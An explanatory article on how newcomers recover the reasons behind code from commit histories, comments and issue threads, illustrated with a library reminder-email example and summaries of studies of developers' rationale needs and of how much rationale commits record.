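# How newcomers reconstruct design intent from commit histories, comments and issue threads

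## What is design intent, and what traces of it does a repository hold?

Design intent is what the author of a piece of code was trying to achieve, and why they chose this way of achieving it. Code shows what a program does, but usually much less of the intent behind it. A line that makes a program wait two seconds could be a safeguard, a workaround for a fault in someone else's code, or a leftover from debugging, and anyone who wants to remove it needs to know which. Rationale is a broader term for the reasons behind a change or a design, including its purpose, its limits and the options the author rejected.

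Newcomers, who took no part in a project's earlier decisions, have to reconstruct design intent most often. They can ask the author, if the author is still around and remembers. Otherwise, they have the repository, which is the project's shared store of files and their change history, and whatever discussion people wrote down around it. Any such written item, from a one-line comment to a long argument under a bug report, counts as an artifact.

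An AI coding agent has a more extreme version of the same problem because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before," as the AI company Anthropic put it in a sentence quoted by VentureBeat. A fresh agent, meaning a new run with only the repository and its instructions, has to work out what an earlier instance wanted without being able to ask it.

### One small change

Suppose a town library runs a program that emails readers whose books are overdue. One Monday in March, a librarian opens issue 212 (an issue is a bug report or request) on the project's website, reporting that only 30 of 143 readers received their reminder.

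The report and the discussion under it make up an issue thread. In this one, a developer, Ruth, writes that the library's mail provider accepts at most 30 messages a minute and refused the rest. Her colleague Daniel suggests the provider's bulk service, which takes a whole batch at once. Ruth answers that it costs extra and the library cannot change its contract before July.

There is one thing Ruth does not write. She first tried having the program resend whatever the provider refused, and the provider locked the library's account for an hour. She dropped the idea and told nobody. Then she added a single line:

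```
 for reader in overdue:
     send_reminder(reader)
+    sleep(2)  # not too fast
```

The words after the # sign are a code comment, text for human readers that the computer ignores. The plus sign marks the line as added. A listing of added and removed lines like this one is called a diff.

Ruth now records her work as a commit in Git, the most common version control program (software that keeps every recorded state of a project). Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in the project's history. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a commit points to a snapshot of the whole project at one moment and to the commit or commits that came before it. Git compares two snapshots on demand to compute the diff, which people tend to mistake for the commit itself. Each commit also has a free-text commit message. Ruth's reads "Pause between reminder emails so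 the provider accepts them all. Fixes #212."

Ruth opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commit into the main version of the program, with a description and room for discussion. Daniel does the code review, which means he reads the diff and comments on it before it is merged. He asks whether one second would be enough. Ruth answers that it wouldn't, because the limit is 30 a minute, and he approves the pull request.

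Two years later Ruth has left. A newcomer wonders why the nightly run is so slow, finds the pause, and runs git blame on the file. According to Git's manual, this command shows the revision and author that last modified each line. The newcomer uses it to find Ruth's commit, sees "#212" in the commit message, and finds most of the explanation in that issue thread.

That search worked because each step led to the next. If somebody had already deleted the pause, git blame would have had no line to annotate. The manual warns that the output doesn't cover deleted or replaced lines, so the reader would have to search the history by other means. Issue threads and pull requests also usually live on the hosting website, not in Git. Someone who has only a copy of the repository can read the code, the comment and the commit message, but has only the number of the thread or pull request, not its contents.

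### What "why" can mean

Researchers often define the rationale of a commit as the answer to "why was this code implemented this way?" In *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022) point out that this question combines several, and that developers in earlier studies had meant different things by it.

A developer may want to know what the code is for, why the change was needed, or why the author did it this way and not another. In Ruth's case, the code keeps the program under the provider's limit, and the change was needed because 113 readers went without a reminder. The author's reasons for doing it this way involve the bulk service, the contract and the locked account.

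A newcomer who knows what the pause is for might still replace it with code that sends at full speed and resends whatever the provider refuses. That code serves the same purpose, but it also locks the account. Knowing the purpose is enough to stop people from deleting the line, but not from trying to improve it in a way that Ruth already tried. One developer described something close to such a deletion to Al Safwan and colleagues. The developer had given up on working out why some code checked its input redundantly, and later removed the check because the code made more sense without it.

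Under a draft that Git contributors discussed on the project's mailing list in 2022, code and comments would explain how the code works and what it assumes about its surroundings, while the commit message would explain what the author wanted to achieve and why the change was necessary. One contributor replied that the draft left out why the author chose this approach over another, which he or she often looked for in commit messages and didn't find. Ruth's successor needs that answer most. Git's rules for contributors do ask for it, since they say a good message explains the problem, justifies the solution, and lists any alternatives the author considered and discarded. One complaint doesn't establish how often messages omit this information.

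### The fifteen components

Three questions are still too coarse for some purposes, because a newcomer who says "I found the rationale" may have found any of several kinds of information. In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant (2019) listed the separate pieces of information that developers mean by "rationale", called rationale components. Their 2022 study with Elarnaoty extended that work and kept the list.

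The researchers interviewed 20 developers. Each developer first described a time they had investigated a commit to understand it, then broke the question "why is the code this way?" into parts without help. The researchers then showed them a draft of nine components assembled from earlier literature and asked them to criticize and extend it. They called the draft just "this model" so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to like it.

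The participants proposed 18 additions. Two of the researchers then used card sorting, which means writing each idea on a card and grouping the cards that describe similar things. They sorted separately, compared their groups and settled the differences. For instance, they grouped "costs" from the draft with "limitation", "impact" and "merge conflict/success" from the interviews, and named the group Side Effects. They sorted 27 cards into 15 components under four themes: the objective of a change, its design, its execution and its evaluation. By the 15th interview, the participants had stopped bringing up anything new.

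Here is the whole list, with the questions slightly shortened and Ruth's change filled in.

| Theme | Component and question | Ruth's change | Where a newcomer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal: what did the developer want to achieve? | The provider accepts every reminder | Commit message |
| | Need: why did the developer need to achieve that? | 113 readers got no reminder | Issue thread |
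| | Benefits: what good does it do? | Readers hear about a late book before the fine grows | Nowhere, but easy to guess |
| Design | Constraints: what limited the choice? | 30 messages a minute; no new contract before July | Issue thread |
| | Alternatives: what else could the developer have done? | Use the bulk service; resend refused messages | Bulk service in the issue thread, resending nowhere |
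| | Selected Alternative: why these changes and not others? | A pause needs no new contract and does not trip the provider's lock | Half of it in the issue thread |
| | Dependency: which other changes does this one depend on? | None | Nowhere |
| Execution | Committer: who changed the code? | Ruth | Git |
| | Time: why at that time? | The next batch was due that night | Git has the date only |
| | Location: which artifacts changed? | The file with the reminder code | Git |
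| | Modifications: what specific changes? | One added line | Git |
| | Explanation of Modifications: what are the details of the implementation? | The loop waits two seconds after each message | The code |
| Evaluation | Validation: how do the changes achieve the goal? | At that pace the program stays within the limit | Code review, in part |
| | Maturity Stage: how mature is the code? | A stopgap until July | Nowhere |
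| | Side Effects: what else does the change cause? | The nightly run takes nearly five minutes longer | Nowhere |

The list includes every component that at least one participant wanted, even if others struck it out, because the researchers were after everything a developer might look for. This makes it useful as a checklist but too inclusive to be a good definition. The draft also influenced the list, since nine of the fifteen components descend from it. The researchers argue that people who added so much were not simply agreeing, which is fair, though someone can add six components and still accept nine that he or she would never have named. Of the six that came purely from the interviews, Constraints is the one Ruth's case depends on.

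Some participants did object. Three of the 20 removed Location because knowing which file changed does not explain why it changed. Two removed Modifications as too low-level. One removed Validation because it explains why the code is correct, not why it changed. Three removed Alternatives, one protesting that they are "not something that you actually implement!" Others complained of overlap. One wanted to merge Goal with Need, and another thought Goal already contained Benefits.

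The objection to Location seems right if the subject is intent, because a file name is where a reader starts looking for a reason but is not itself the reason. The objection to Alternatives seems wrong because of the fact the participant gives, that nobody implements the rejected option. The code therefore cannot show that option, and a reader who does not find it in writing has little else to go on. Al Safwan and colleagues concede that components can overlap, with two having the same answer for a given commit. Goal and Need plainly differ for Ruth's change, but they probably would not for a typo fix.

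The list also omits the assumptions behind a design and its known weaknesses, which none of the 20 developers brought up. Research on design rationale, an older field that looks at whole systems and their architecture, includes both. Ruth's pause depends on the assumption that no other program sends mail through the same account. If the library later adds a newsletter program that uses this account, the two programs together will break the limit, even though each behaves as its author intended.

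The researchers say they don't expect a developer to record all fifteen components for one line of code, and they recommend the list as a reminder of what might be worth recording. Other researchers also use the list. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), for example, uses such components to sort what people wrote in commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and comments.

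### What Git fills in by itself

Four of the fifteen rows (Committer, Time, Location and Modifications) are at least partly answered without any effort, though even these answers are a little less reliable than they look.

Git records both the author, who wrote a change, and the committer, who entered it in the history, and they can be different people. Git's chapter on how it stores objects explains that the committer's name and email address are whatever the user has put in the settings. GitHub's article shows a fix to Git from October 2020 that Jeff King wrote and Junio Hamano, the project's maintainer, committed about eight hours later, so a newcomer with a question about that fix should look for King.

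A commit's timestamp shows when the developer made the change, but not why they made it then, which is the component in the list. Ruth's commit is dated a Monday afternoon in March. She settled for a pause instead of waiting for a better contract because a batch was due to go out that night, and the commit doesn't include that reason.

Location and Modifications come from comparing snapshots, which is mostly reliable except when files are renamed. Git does not record renames, so it has to infer them. If one file disappears and another appears with the same content, or by default with more than half its lines in common, Git treats the pair as a possible rename. The history of a file that was heavily rewritten when it was moved can therefore seem to start on the day of the move. One participant in the 2022 study said the search is usually harder when code has moved around so much that version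 control loses track of its origin.

The other eleven components are in the repository only if somebody writes them down or a reader can work them out from the code. Readers can often work out the Explanation of Modifications, since the code is the implementation. They can sometimes work out Side Effects too, as when a newcomer multiplies two seconds by 143 readers and gets the five minutes. Constraints are harder to infer, because nothing about the number 2 suggests a mail provider's limit, and the comment "not too fast" would fit many other explanations. Ruth's attempt at resending can't be recovered at all, because she never committed it and no artifact mentions the hour when the account was locked.

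## What do newcomers ask about unfamiliar code, and where do they look?

Most searches are messier than that of Ruth's successor, who had one question and found a commit message with an issue number in it. Studies of newcomers tend to be small (one had eight people, another 18), while the larger ones are of experienced staff, mostly at Microsoft. Those are informative too, because even someone with nine years at a company runs into code they have never seen. But unlike experienced staff, newcomers often don't know whom to ask, which matters a good deal when nobody has written the answer down.

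### What newcomers struggle with

Begel and Simon (2008), in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, followed eight recent graduates at Microsoft during their first six months as developers, observing them for 85 hours in total. They sorted the graduates' difficulties into communication, collaboration, technical problems, cognition and orientation. Begel also gave a talk, *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), and according to a listener's notes, his main conclusion was that poor communication caused most of the trouble, ahead of any lack of technical skill. According to the same notes, new developers read far more code and documentation than they write.

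Graduates are a special case because they have to learn how a company works while they learn the code. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010), in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, tried to separate the two. They interviewed 18 newcomers on 18 projects at IBM, most of them experienced developers who had joined an ongoing project within the past year. After the first four interviews, the researchers looked for people who already knew the company, because recent hires had talked more about the organization than about the project. Each participant sketched the project as they might to introduce it to another developer, then explained the sketch in an hour-long phone interview.

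All 18 newcomers mentioned the technologies they had to learn, such as programming languages and libraries, and they generally managed without much difficulty. Fourteen mentioned the detailed design of particular components and how those components behave when the program runs, which was a bigger obstacle. Most of the newcomers' tasks depended on this knowledge, and their teams had often documented it least, so they asked technical questions, looked for examples in the code and experimented.

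Eight of the 18 raised the rationale behind the design. They had to fix, change or reuse code whose authors were no longer around, and they looked for the reasons by asking people. One was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the team had built the feature that way deliberately, to comply with a standard. Someone who read only the code and the report could easily have treated the behavior as a defect and changed it. On teams with a strict procedure for handling issues, the issue tracker also helped newcomers recover the rationale.

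The interview questions changed as the study went on, and Dagenais and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies, so eight out of 18 doesn't mean that fewer than half of newcomers need rationale. The study does show that experienced people who change projects have this problem, so it isn't limited to new graduates.

In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) ran two surveys and 11 interviews at Microsoft and found that almost every team had a "team historian", the person everyone goes to with questions about the code. The historian is often the lead developer and the one who has worked on the code longest. Newcomers rarely explore the code unguided. They often get a mentor, in many cases the historian, as a first point of contact. The team also gives them bugs chosen to introduce the code at low risk, and reviews their first changes with extra care.

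The interviewees also reported that newcomers are much more likely than their colleagues to read the team's design documents. This makes sense, since newcomers have few colleagues to ask yet and don't want to annoy them with too many questions. But it means that the people who rely most on the documents are the least able to notice when one is out of date.

### The questions developers ask

The most direct evidence on what developers ask comes from watching them work. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed 17 developers at Microsoft over two months. An observer sat with each developer, took notes by hand, and asked them to narrate their work as if to a newcomer on the team. The researchers sorted every search for information into 21 types.

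Fifteen of the 17 developers wanted to know at some point what their coworkers were doing, which made this the most widespread need. Eleven wanted to know what code had caused a particular state of the program. On design, seven asked what the program was supposed to do, six asked why code was implemented the way it was, six asked what a change would imply, and four asked what some code was for.

These questions often came up while developers were working on something else. To tell whether a strange value in a variable is wrong, a developer needs to know whether the designer expected that value and deliberately ignored it, or never thought of it. One developer settled a smaller question of this sort by yelling across the hall to ask whether B was a legal letter in a license key.

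For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently asked. They received 371 questions, which they reduced to 94 distinct ones in 21 categories. Rationale was the largest category with 42 questions, followed by intent and implementation with 32. Debugging had 26, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) had 25, and code history had 23.

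The most common rationale question, asked by 15 developers, was why the code wasn't done some other way. Fourteen asked why it was done this way, nine asked whether it was intentional, accidental or a hack, and four asked how it had ever worked. The most common question falls under Alternatives, a component of rationale that three of the developers interviewed by Al Safwan and colleagues wanted to remove from the list. Perhaps people undervalue alternatives when asked to define rationale, but want to know about them when they are stuck.

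LaToza and Myers found that no single question dominated, and questions about rationale made up only about 11% of the total. Their counts show which questions people remembered as hard, so a question that developers ask daily and answer in a minute would hardly appear.

### How hard are the answers to find?

Here two studies at the same company seem to contradict each other.

LaToza and colleagues gave developers a list of 19 possible problems. Understanding the rationale behind a piece of code ranked first, with 66% calling it a serious problem. Only 17% said the same about understanding code they had written themselves a while ago. More developers agreed that it takes a lot of effort to find out why code is implemented the way it is (82%) than what it is trying to accomplish (62%).

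Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, surveyed 180 developers, testers and program managers, who had been at Microsoft for nine years on average. Respondents ranked rationale as the most important thing to know about a change. They also rated it among the easiest to find out, as long as the change had an informative description.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different situations in mind. Tao and colleagues asked about changes, and the most common occasion for studying one was reviewing someone else's, picked by 67% of participants. A change under review is new, and its author is available and wants it approved. LaToza and colleagues asked about pieces of code, which may be years old and have been edited by many people. Newcomers are usually in the second situation. The condition that the description be informative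 also matters. For *Software History under the Lens* (2015), Codoban, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues surveyed 217 developers about the difficulties of reading history. The most common complaint, made by 66%, was uninformative commit messages.

Al Safwan and colleagues combined their 20 interviews with a survey of 26 more developers. Of the group, 56% looked for the rationale of a commit several times a week or more, including 27% who did so several times a day. Without it, 7% could not finish their work and another 30% struggled. Most found the rationale often or almost always, while 11% rarely or almost never did.

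A typical search took less than ten minutes for 55% of them. In hard cases, 68% spent more than 20 minutes and 46% spent more than half an hour. One participant said the time in hard cases depends on how quickly the other person responds, so some of that time is presumably spent waiting.

These figures are more encouraging than the 66% who saw a serious problem, but they come from a small group, where 11% is about five people. They also depend on each developer's own judgment of whether they had found the rationale, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. The same participants rated Goal as fairly easy to find, and Alternatives, Side Effects and Constraints as among the hardest, so some of the searches they counted as successes may have found only the Goal.

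Participants were often investigating code from their own team. Of the situations they described, 41% involved code by others on the team, and 12% involved the developer's own code. One participant said the decision had been made by a person "who also happened to be me." In another 24%, the code came from outside the team.

### Where they look first

Developers start with the code. LaToza and colleagues asked developers how they divided the time they spent understanding code. On average, they reported spending 42% of it reading the source, 20% using a debugger (a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program), and 16% reading the messages attached to changes or comparing versions. The survey counted conversation separately, so these figures exclude it.

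When the code didn't give them the answer, developers mostly asked colleagues in person rather than turning to bug reports, specifications, design documents or old emails.

Developers use the commit history more than the rest of the record. In the survey by Codoban and colleagues, 85% of respondents called it important to their work and 61% consulted it at least several times a day. The researchers also interviewed 14 developers from 11 companies, who averaged 13 years of experience. The interviewees used changes from about the last two weeks mainly to keep up with their colleagues and their own unfinished work. They used older history to find out why a piece of code was the way it was, or to infer past requirements from the code.

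To find the right commit, interviewees first narrowed the history by following a stretch of code back through its versions, searching for a keyword, or limiting the dates. For example, if a feature worked on Monday and was broken by Friday, the developer looked at the commits in between. They then skimmed for promising commits before trying to understand one properly.

They used the commit message and the diff for skimming. For the deeper reasons, asking the author or another knowledgeable colleague worked best. But a good commit message could be enough. One interviewee, whose team wrote very explicit messages, described going from a puzzling line to its commit and finding the intent there. Others had less luck, and poor messages were not the only reason. In the survey, 54% had trouble with tangled commits, which mix changes made for different purposes, and 47% had trouble with the amount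 of information.

Developers read the code, and often the commit message, before they ask. They tend to skip anything that takes longer to find, including the kind of discussion in which Ruth explained the provider's limit.

### Why ask a colleague before searching the documents?

The simplest reason is that the colleague is often the only one who knows. Ko and colleagues found that coworkers were the most frequent source of information overall, and that in most cases knowledge about design existed only in coworkers' minds. One developer described long design meetings that ended in a consensus, but nobody wrote down the reasons for it. Ruth's knowledge that her attempt at resending had failed is of this kind, and a short conversation might have brought it up if she had still been at the library.

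Even when a design document exists, it may not be worth looking for. The developers LaToza and colleagues interviewed kept design documents on internal websites without a usable search function, so they had to click through folders for something that might not be there. If they found it, they couldn't be sure it still matched the code, so they had to read the code anyway. Interviewees said teams almost never updated these documents, but respondents to the later survey said their teams kept 51% of them up to date. The researchers could not reconcile the two accounts.

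Two of the developers whom Ko and colleagues observed had design documents that answered some of their questions: a user interface prototype and a formal grammar. When the developers doubted a document's accuracy, they went back to asking coworkers.

Conversation also suits this kind of question. Developers had trouble wording their questions, especially about a complicated sequence of events in a running program. A colleague can ask what they mean, draw on a whiteboard, or point out that they are asking about the wrong thing. Written answers work less well, even from the same colleague. Developers told LaToza and colleagues that email answers could take hours or days, that people misread them, and that they gave too much or too little detail.

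When a newcomer asks a teammate for help, the teammate has to stop working. In the 2006 survey, 62% of developers said that switching tasks so often because of requests from teammates or managers was a serious problem. People who lose their train of thought have to reconstruct it, and may introduce a bug if they get it wrong. Still, all the interviewees considered interruptions a valuable part of how they worked. Al Safwan and colleagues heard from one developer who searches alone for half an hour before interrupting somebody, which seems a reasonable compromise.

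Developers hardly ever write down the answer they get, even when it was hard to get and has just proved useful. Adding a comment means submitting a change, perhaps with a review and a round of tests. Some interviewees also felt that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough to put in the code, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert. These reasons are understandable, but because the answer goes unrecorded, the next person has to ask again, and searching the record remains unlikely to help.

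All of this is harder for newcomers. Even among the mostly experienced developers in the 2006 survey, 39% had serious trouble finding the right person to talk to about a piece of code, and 34% had trouble getting enough time with senior colleagues who knew it. A mentor solves much of this problem. But the newcomers in these studies worked for large companies, where colleagues sat nearby or could at least be reached by phone, while a volunteer joining an open-source project may have only a mailing list.

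### When the search fails

Observing developers gives a somewhat different picture of failed searches than questioning them does. Ko and colleagues rarely saw anyone abandon a search for good. Developers postponed searches instead, and 15 of the 17 put off decisions because they lacked knowledge about the design. Often the only person with that knowledge was unavailable. "Why was the code implemented this way?" was among the questions that most often went unanswered. Many of the teams were fixing bugs at the time, which probably moved some questions up the ranking. An observer who leaves at the end of a session also can't know how many postponed searches the developer later resumed.

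Al Safwan and colleagues asked their interviewees and 26 respondents in a separate survey when they give up, and sorted the answers into eight reasons. Since people could name several, the shares below are of all 69 mentions.

| Reason for giving up | Share of mentions | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| State of the code | 20% | The commit is too large to follow, or the variables have poor names |
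| Documentation | 19% | The commit message is vague or missing |
| Effort | 17% | The search has already taken half an hour or an hour |
| Personnel | 12% | The author or the manager who decided has left |
| The developer's own knowledge | 9% | The programming language or the mathematics is unfamiliar |
| Emotions | 4% | The developer is frustrated, or afraid of intruding |
| Effect on the team's productivity; the team's deadlines | 7% for the two together | A partner can't continue, or a release is close |

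The remaining 12% of responses either gave no usable reason or came from people who said they never give up. One of these people goes for a run or sleeps on the problem, then tries again the next day.

The study doesn't separate newcomers from veterans. Lack of knowledge and fear of intruding presumably hinder newcomers more, since they have more to learn and don't yet know which colleagues mind being interrupted, while unreadable commits are an obstacle for anyone.

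About a third of the participants named more than one reason, usually including missing documentation. When only the documentation was missing, developers could often manage by asking the author. In three cases the author was also gone, which left few other options.

Developers who give up on finding the reason behind code still have to do something with it. One participant, after about an hour, makes the best judgment possible and moves on. One team could not understand a decision by a project manager who had left, so it made a new decision. Another participant, rushing to fix a bug before a release, made up a rationale for the faulty change and based a temporary fix on it.

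## How much of the reasoning behind a change is written down?

A newcomer may have to make up a reason for a change if nobody wrote down the real one. Surveys can't measure how often reasons are written down, because a developer who gives up after an hour doesn't know whether the answer was in a thread they never opened. To find out, researchers have to take a set of commits and read everything people wrote about each one.

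*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* counts the rationale people had written down for 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. Spring Boot and Dubbo help developers build applications and services, OkHttp and Retrofit send requests over the web, and JUnit4 runs tests. The count comes from two human readers, though the paper also introduces Argus, a tool that uses a language model to search for rationale.

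### How the researchers counted

They collected commit messages, issue threads, pull requests, code reviews, inline comments and Javadoc, the structured documentation that Java developers write above a class or method. To find the discussions linked to a commit, they searched its message for issue numbers and web addresses, and searched GitHub for threads that mentioned the commit. This gave them 339 artifacts.

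The two annotators compared each linked thread with the diff and kept 49 of 77 pull requests and 24 of 37 issues. More than a third of the threads were irrelevant. For example, a pull request might mention the commit in passing while proposing a different change. A newcomer who follows every link will waste time on these threads as well. Removing them left 291 artifacts with 2,602 sentences.

For each commit, the annotators then read the diff, the surrounding code and all the artifacts before labeling each sentence with any rationale components it expressed. They worked independently in rounds of 10 to 13 commits. After each round they settled their disagreements and refined their written rules. Over six rounds, their agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly when a reason was implicit or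 spread over several sentences, when one sentence expressed two components, or when one annotator understood the technology better.

Labeling and reconciling took about 63 hours, or an hour per commit. That is far longer than developers usually spend on a search, so these counts reflect what a very patient reader could find.

The researchers left out six of the fifteen components. Git or the code supplies five of them, and the annotators couldn't reliably tell the sixth, Benefits, from Need.

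### What was there to find

The annotators found a Goal for 61 of the 63 commits, a Need for 34, Alternatives for nine and Constraints for none. The table shows where they found each of the nine components and in how many commits.

| Component | Only in the commit message | In the message and elsewhere | Only elsewhere | Nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Need | 2 | 8 | 24 | 29 |
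| Alternatives | 0 | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| Selected Alternative | 0 | 0 | 4 | 59 |
| Validation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 61 |
| Side Effects | 0 | 0 | 2 | 61 |
| Maturity Stage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 |
| Constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Dependency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

For almost half of the commits, nobody had explained in any of these places why the change was necessary. When someone had, the explanation was usually outside the commit message. The most common rationale question in LaToza and Myers's survey was why the code wasn't done another way, but only nine commits here came with any mention of an alternative, and only four came with the author's reason for preferring the chosen approach.

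In one commit to Retrofit, the change and the reason for it are recorded in different places. According to its message, the commit adds the ability to set a status code on a successful response. A status code is the number a web server returns with its answer, such as 200 for "OK". The diff contains a new method that accepts any code from 200 to 299. Neither the message nor the diff identifies who wanted this. According to the first comment in the pull request, people writing tests had no way to check how their program would handle a less common success, such as 204, which means that the server has nothing to send back.

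Need appeared in six or seven commits in each project. Alternatives appeared in nine commits overall, eight of them from OkHttp and Spring Boot and none from Dubbo or Retrofit. Perhaps some projects are more used to debating options in public, but with 12 or 13 commits per project, the difference could also be chance.

These results fit what developers remember. Participants in Al Safwan and colleagues' study named Alternatives, Selected Alternative, Constraints and Maturity Stage among the components people record least often.

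The next table gives the same evidence by type of artifact. The last four columns count sentences, and a sentence that expresses two components is counted in both columns.

| Artifact | Number examined | Number with any rationale | Goal | Need | Alternatives | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 63 | 61 | 68 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull requests | 49 | 42 | 61 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
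| Issues | 24 | 18 | 7 | 39 | 12 | 2 |
| Method documentation | 16 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Class documentation | 57 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inline comments (one set per file) | 68 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code reviews | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Issues are the best source for Need and Alternatives, but also the slowest to read. Issues that contained any rationale averaged 36 sentences, and only about a fifth of those sentences expressed it. Commit messages averaged fewer than two sentences, almost all of which expressed rationale. At most 24 of the 63 commits had a relevant issue.

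The inline comments look nearly useless partly because the annotators asked only whether a comment explained the particular change being studied. A comment that explains an older decision in the same method may still be exactly what a newcomer needs to understand the current code.

### What pushes the counts up or down

The annotators counted any description of what the developer aimed to achieve as a Goal, even a low-level description of the code change. "Pause between reminder emails" would probably be a Goal even if Ruth had left out the rest of her sentence, which contains the purpose. So 61 out of 63 means that people nearly always described the change, but explained its purpose less often.

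The count of zero for Constraints may be too low. The annotators defined Need to cover both why a change was required and why the developer implemented it in a particular way, so they could easily have labelled a sentence about a provider that accepts only 30 messages a minute as Need. Some of the 34 commits with a Need may therefore also state constraints.

Even without this problem, 63 commits are too few to show that developers never record constraints. If they recorded one in every 20 commits on average, a random sample of 63 would have about a 4% chance of containing none (0.95 to the power of 63). The true rate under these definitions is probably below 5%, which is low enough to matter to a newcomer.

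The counts also don't measure how often developers had anything to record. Somebody who corrects a typo hasn't considered alternatives, so nine out of 63 isn't the rate at which developers write down the options they reject. This matters less for Need, since every change has some reason, though it may be too obvious to mention.

The sample excludes tangled commits, which probably makes the record look better than it is. If a commit mixes three changes and its message explains only one, a newcomer interested in the other two learns nothing about them. Including such commits might not have lowered the counts, however, because a whole commit counts if its message has a single sentence about Need.

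It also excludes very large commits, which probably creates a bias in the opposite direction. People argue about major redesigns at length, so they are likely to put rejected options and limits in writing. The remaining commits seem to be mostly small. The researchers later showed programmers 18 of them, chosen partly for variety in size, and 13 of those had diffs of at most 15 lines.

Leaving out chat and mailing lists can only have lowered the counts. Dubbo has a public mailing list archive, but the researchers found none for Spring Boot, and no public chat channel for any of the five projects. They used only sources they could collect and link in the same way for all five. Some of the 29 commits without a Need may have had one in an email or a private conversation, but a newcomer without access to either couldn't read it.

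### The same projects with better figures

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the same five projects in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, and the later study took its 63 commits from their collection. They sampled 1,649 messages by 339 developers, removed 52 commits that contained more than one change, and sorted the rest by whether the message explained what had changed and why. On average, 56% explained both, 28% explained only what, and 12% explained only why. About 68% of messages therefore explained why, whereas the later study found a Need in only 10 of 63.

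The gap exists mainly because Tian and colleagues counted some messages as giving a reason when the reason wasn't in the message itself. They accepted a link to an issue or pull request, and they accepted messages with no stated reason if they considered it common sense, as in "fix typo a->an". They later re-examined 271 messages that they had rated as explaining both what changed and why, and found that 19 gave only a link as the reason and another 49 gave no reason because it seemed obvious. A quarter of these messages therefore didn't state a reason in their own words. If this holds for the whole sample, about 42% of all messages explained the change and also gave a reason in writing.

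"Why" was also broader than Need. Tian and colleagues counted it as a reason when one developer wrote of adding methods "for easier subclassing", meaning to make the code easier for others to extend. The later annotators would probably have called this a Goal, or a benefit, which they didn't count. The most common kind of reason in the closer look was a description of where and how an error occurs. The later study accepted such a description as a Need only if it also conveyed the motivation for the change.

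Tian and colleagues' rules are fair for judging whether developers write decent messages, since nobody should have to justify correcting a typo. But a newcomer has to follow the link, and the linked discussion might not contain the reason. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have since cleaned this dataset by also reading the linked issues and pull requests. The later study's narrower count is closer to what a reader gets from the message alone, though it seems too strict about bugs. Someone who learns that a program crashed on unusual input hardly needs to be told why a developer fixed it.

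Outside developers didn't always agree with the labels either. Tian and colleagues asked 30 experienced contributors to classify four messages each, and 102 of the 120 answers matched the labels.

A newcomer is also less likely to find out why somebody rearranged a file than why they fixed a bug. Among the good messages, 46% of those about fixing defects described the problem. Of the messages about improvements such as readability or performance, 34% gave no reason.

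These figures probably overstate how much reasoning the average project records. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose popular, active projects so that their sample would contain enough good messages. Even among these, the share of messages that explained both what changed and why ranged from about 42% in one project to 82% in another. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research on more than 23,000 open-source projects, in which about 14% of messages were empty and 66% had only a few words.

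### A project that asks for reasons

Practice is different in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its contributors are supposed to explain in the commit message why they are making a change and how it affects the kernel. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024), in *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, studied one component, the out-of-memory killer. When a computer runs out of memory, this component ends a running program to keep the whole system from crashing. Developers have a lot to explain about how it chooses which program to end.

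The researchers labeled each sentence in the messages of 366 commits from the 2005 to 2022 history of the component's main file. A sentence could be a decision (what the change does), a supporting fact (how the system behaves now), a rationale (why), or more than one of these. They found rationale in 98.9% of the commits and, on average, in about 61% of a message's sentences.

These percentages come from a generous way of counting rationale. Dhaouadi and colleagues treated words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale because they imply a judgment about the old code. They labeled the sentence "Unify it." as both a decision and a rationale. When the three annotators couldn't agree on a sentence, they kept every label that any of them had given it. Even after they met to discuss the difficult sentences, their agreement was lowest for rationale, at 0.60 on a version of kappa for more than two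 people. They labeled only 49 of the 2,234 sentences as rationale and nothing else.

The Java projects would score nearly as high on the first measure, since 61 of their 63 messages contained at least one rationale component. They would score higher on the second, because a message that consists of one sentence about the Goal counts as 100% rationale. Neither percentage is a good measure of how much a reader learns.

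Message length is more informative, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of rationale. The kernel messages averaged about six sentences, even after the researchers removed links, logs and most of the code. In the Java projects, half of the messages that contained rationale were only one sentence long.

The additional sentences are often what a newcomer needs. One message describes a patch that gives the out-of-memory killer a separate limit on how many lines it may write to the system's log. The author first explains that all parts of the kernel share a single limit, then argues that the killer shouldn't be subject to it just because some other part is flooding the log, and finally describes what the patch does. A reader gets the old behavior, the objection to it and the remedy without opening another page. Like many messages in the dataset, this one gives the decision at the beginning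 and the end and the reasons in between.

The rules probably explain part of this, and so does the way kernel developers work. They send their changes to a mailing list, where they have to use the message to persuade people who may know nothing about the problem. On GitHub, developers can make their case in the pull request, so the commit message can stay short.

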